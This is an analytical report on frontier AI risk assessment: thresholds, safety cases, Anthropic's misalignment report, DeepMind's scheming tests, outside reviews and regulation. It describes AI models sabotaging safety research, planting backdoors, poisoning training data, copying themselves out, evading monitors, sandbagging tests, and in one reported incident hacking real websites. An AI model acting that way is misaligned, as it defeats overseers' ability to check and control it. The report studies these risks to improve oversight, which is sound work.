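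His estimates also show how a risk threshold could become a capability threshold. In his model, the yearly risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus and also helps with planning. A regulator might allow AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. If the added risk is proportional to the number of graduates who gain the ability, that limit corresponds to about 1.2% of graduates. The developer would then need evidence that its AI gives fewer graduates than that the ability to make the virus.

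If the true added risk is ten times Righetti's central estimate, which his range allows, the limit should have been about 0.12% of graduates. Basing decisions on capabilities moves the uncertainty about risk into the choice of threshold, where a reader who sees only the test results won't notice it.

Most companies have not published the first step. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers for SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyberattack model. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. A reader of such a policy can find out which abilities trigger extra safeguards, but not how much risk the company thinks will remain afterwards.

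Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is hard to test. A model would cross it if automation doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic can't observe that directly before using the model, so one of its substitutes is a test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved. According to Mowshowitz, an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic had to use judgement to set the 85% figure.

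Tests also become less useful as models improve, because once nearly every new model gets a top score, the score can't show whether the latest one has crossed a threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

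Companies can also move a threshold. By August 2026 Anthropic had revised its definitions for automated research and novel weapons. Mowshowitz thinks the new weapons threshold is narrower, because it depends only on whether a model could replace scarce human experts. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model that seems harmless crosses it, and to act on an obvious danger that falls just short of one. He may be right that they will often make sensible decisions, but a threshold used this way no longer prevents the after-the-fact reasoning that Koessler and colleagues wanted it to prevent.

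### Safety cases

A threshold defines when a company should act, but not whether its safeguards are good enough. To assess the safeguards, some developers prepare a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposed adapting the method for advanced AI from its existing use in six British industries.

Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that such a document can contain. An inability argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause the harm. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model has those abilities. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

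*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to write a misalignment safety case for its model Claude Opus 4. The work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced a 60-page report on nine ways the model might cause a catastrophe. Bowman found that the standard division of safety cases into capability, alignment and control was inadequate for current models, which could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. He also found that working with a real system exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

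### How Anthropic argued in August 2026

The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a similar form, and is one of the most detailed structured qualitative assessments published by any developer. The threat is that a model might, on its own initiative, use its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with the organisation's work or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide a backdoor in code, corrupt the training data of future models, copy itself to outside computers or undermine a government's decisions.

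Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would have to find the computation unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the written principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow. It calls misalignment "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of situations, so that testers would probably encounter it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in narrow ones.

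Anthropic then divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment, and breaks each of these down in the same way:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

This has the same kind of structure as a quantitative risk model, but Anthropic uses words instead of numbers. The table lists its eight numbered claims and the type of argument in each.

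| Claim | Anthropic's verdict | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Inability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Alignment |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely | Alignment |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low | Alignment |
| 5. Safeguards limit the harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Control |
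| 6. Safeguards limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Control |
| 7. The list of threats | Sufficient | Coverage |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | Low | Coverage |

"Covert capabilities" in the first claim means the ability to get round the checks that Anthropic relies on to understand and restrain a model.

The layout lets critics dispute individual claims, which they could not do if they saw only the overall rating. Mowshowitz went through the claims one at a time, accepted the first four with reservations, and rejected the sixth. He argues that if pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, the safeguards have already missed it once, so they are unlikely to limit the harm.

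The overall rating, which rose from "very low" to "low", is harder to assess. None of the definitions Mowshowitz discusses attaches a probability to these words, and he complains that without a strict definition the conclusion is bound to be "kind of vibey". By his account, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain, partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating may therefore reflect weaker evidence, a higher risk or both.

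Mowshowitz also found an inconsistency that can be seen without numerical estimates. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating couldn't be "very low", however strong the other seven claims were.

### Three failures that are each "very unlikely"

Mowshowitz's objection about safeguards that have already failed once applies to any assessment that relies on several layers of protection. In a hypothetical system, a catastrophe happens only if three safeguards all fail, and an assessor calls each failure "very unlikely", which means 5% to 20% on the American intelligence scale.

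| Relationship between the failures | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0125% | 0.8% |
| Always happen together | 5% | 20% |

The highest figure is 1,600 times the lowest, and "three very unlikely failures" describes all four.

In most real systems, safeguard failures are partly dependent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it does, each of three safeguards has an 80% chance of failing, and if it doesn't, each has a 3% chance, with failures independent within each case. Each safeguard then has an overall failure chance of 10.7%, which is still "very unlikely". Multiplying the three overall chances together gives a 0.12% chance that all three fail. The correct figure is 5.1%, about 40 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the model has the covert capabilities.

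Anthropic's first claim works like this shared cause, and the company acknowledges that if the claim is false, many of the others fail too. A reader can therefore tell that the safeguards are not independent, but can't tell whether the joint risk is closer to 0.1% or to 5%. Giving a number for each safeguard wouldn't settle this, because three estimates of 10.7% don't show how the failures are related. Anthropic could help more by estimating the chance that the first claim is false and the overall risk if it is.

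The same dependence affects the third claim. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence that its models don't have unknown pervasive misalignment. It concludes from two of them that such misalignment is "unlikely", from the other two that it is only "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if they are at least partly independent. But two of them, the record of earlier models and the tests of the current ones, depend on the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed a badly misaligned model. If the models can hide what they are doing, both are much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

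Verbal estimates can also obscure how quickly probability falls over a chain of steps. For part of the fifth claim, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try to cause harm more than once, that some attempts would take place where the company was watching, that monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then limit the damage. If each step is "likely" given the previous one, meaning 55% to 80% on the intelligence scale, all four have a 9% to 41% chance of happening. For the whole chain to be "likely", each step needs a probability of about 86%. Anthropic may well believe its steps are that strong, but readers can't tell that from the word "likely".

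### What the list leaves out

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument. Models might be better at hiding things than it believes, abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, models might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some narrow forms of misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Mowshowitz praises the openness but complains that Anthropic sometimes concedes an objection without changing its conclusion. Nothing in the argument requires Anthropic to raise the rating of a claim when a limitation affects it. The general increase from "very low" to "low" may account for all four limitations or only one.

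Written steps can do least to support the seventh claim, that the list of threats is sufficient. Anthropic prepared its defences with these eight routes in mind, so good answers to all eight provide little evidence about a ninth that nobody has thought of. Mowshowitz also points out that the threat model covers only intentional harm, and not damage an AI causes through carelessness while pursuing some other goal. He thinks recent incidents at OpenAI mostly involved carelessness of this kind.

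One of Anthropic's failures also weakens the assumption that the company would notice trouble. During an evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating for biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low" because the rating had assumed working filters, and the filters on contractor traffic had long been failing. The Next Web considers this failure more serious than the change in the misalignment rating that most news coverage led with. The correction was possible because the argument for the February rating was written down, so anyone could see that it relied on the filters. But Anthropic again did not say how much the estimated risk had changed.

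### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI relies heavily on capability thresholds. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. This puts the burden of proof on the company, since an unclear result is a reason to wait. A rule that required proof of a dangerous capability would have allowed the release to go ahead.

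Outsiders were later able to test OpenAI's "Critical" rating. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The safety filters were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still concluded that the result supported the rating. A statement that the risk of a serious cyberattack was "moderate" would have been much harder to check.

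The companies have analysed loss of control less thoroughly. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found no substantive analysis of it in the documents that accompanied Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although OpenAI reported considerably more relevant evidence. Both companies have since released stronger models, and Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that its newer model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such behaviour. Inferring a level of risk from a test result like that still requires a further argument.

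DeepMind has developed tests of whether a model is capable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Five test whether the model can work out how to get around oversight, and eleven test whether it understands its own situation. The researchers consider both abilities necessary for successful scheming, so a model that fails the tests should be incapable of it.

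This inability argument depends on a complete list of the necessary abilities and on models trying their best in the tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is capable of scheming, and the tests detect 90% of capable models and never flag an incapable one. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to 2.4%. But if half of the capable models that would have been detected recognise the tests and fail on purpose, the chance falls only to 12%. The test results are identical in both cases, so DeepMind needs separate evidence that its models aren't deliberately underperforming.

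*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to the published safety case. The reviewers raised new concerns that they considered serious enough to affect what the safety case covers and whether it should be used to make decisions. They warn that developers who write their own safety cases face conflicting incentives and confirmation bias.

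### What outside reviewers can see

An outsider who has only the document can check whether its conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true. Readers of Anthropic's February report, for example, could not have discovered the filter failure. In a smaller case in April, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publication to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

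METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments under different conditions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the assessment. METR's review found that the evidence did not adequately support a rating of "very low".

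Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews. A right of veto does harm even if a company never uses it, because readers can't know whether the company has blocked other critical reviews.

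Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes rules for choosing outside reviewers and for what they may see. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, could also have asked for an outside review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of an earlier version of the policy, calls the Risk Reports a gain in transparency but notes that they depend largely on what the company reports about itself.

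SaferAI's review covered more companies but was limited to their policies. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The table compares the typical company with a hypothetical one that followed the best available practice on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median company | Best practice on every criterion |
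|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

A company could greatly improve its governance by copying its competitors, but it would find much less to copy in their risk analysis. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified.

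The scores warrant some caution. SaferAI based the criteria on its own earlier proposal for managing AI risk, which calls for an explicit limit on the probability and severity of harm, so companies that describe their limits in words start at a disadvantage. The reviewers also scored companies' written policies, which may differ from their practice, and acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. But the finding about vague limits doesn't depend on the scoring system, because readers can check that the companies' documents don't define "acceptable".

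Stelling and colleagues also object that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Each company can then honestly report a small increase while the total risk grows. If each new model adds 10% to the existing risk, ten releases multiply it by 2.6. Anthropic's August assessment covered both the absolute risk and how much its models add to the risk from other developers' models, which at least lets readers see the difference.

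In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, an outside reader, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic had listed a similar limitation in August, that abilities can change suddenly with scale. A developer can allow for this by setting the threshold below the dangerous level, as Stelling and colleagues recommend. But the margin has to be larger than the biggest jump from one test to the next, and nobody knows how big that might be.

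### What regulators accept

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria and estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimates can be in words, a matrix or numbers. Signatories must also define risk levels by what a model can do, so European rules broadly follow the compromise that Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024.

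This flexibility lets a company assess a novel threat without inventing a probability, but the AI Office may receive "moderate" from one company and 0.5% from another for similar models, with no way to tell which risk is larger. The regulator could partly fix this by asking each company what range of probabilities each of its terms covers. The answers matter more now that the Commission can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) dates this power from August 2026.

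The California law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The rule may discourage precise commitments, because it is much easier to show that a developer broke a promise to stop at a 0.1% yearly risk than a promise to take "appropriate" action.

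California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition gives a number for the harm but not for its likelihood. In a June proposal for wider American rules, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition in line with California's. The rules would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would determine which companies must assess their risks, but would not limit how much risk they may take.

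Researchers at Oxford have proposed that developers estimate risks numerically where they can build a model and use systematic qualitative modelling everywhere else. Anthropic's August assessment already looks somewhat like this, with a chain of probabilities for novel biological weapons and verbal claims for misalignment. Under the proposed rule, a company that preferred words would have to explain why it couldn't build a model. It is hard to decide where such a model is possible. For example, there is hardly any data to support numbers for the four steps in Anthropic's argument about catching a misaligned model, though anyone could assign them. A regulator would need to check where a company's numbers came from as well as whether it had supplied them.

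American federal policy is still developing. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be in place a month before they have a common standard to apply.
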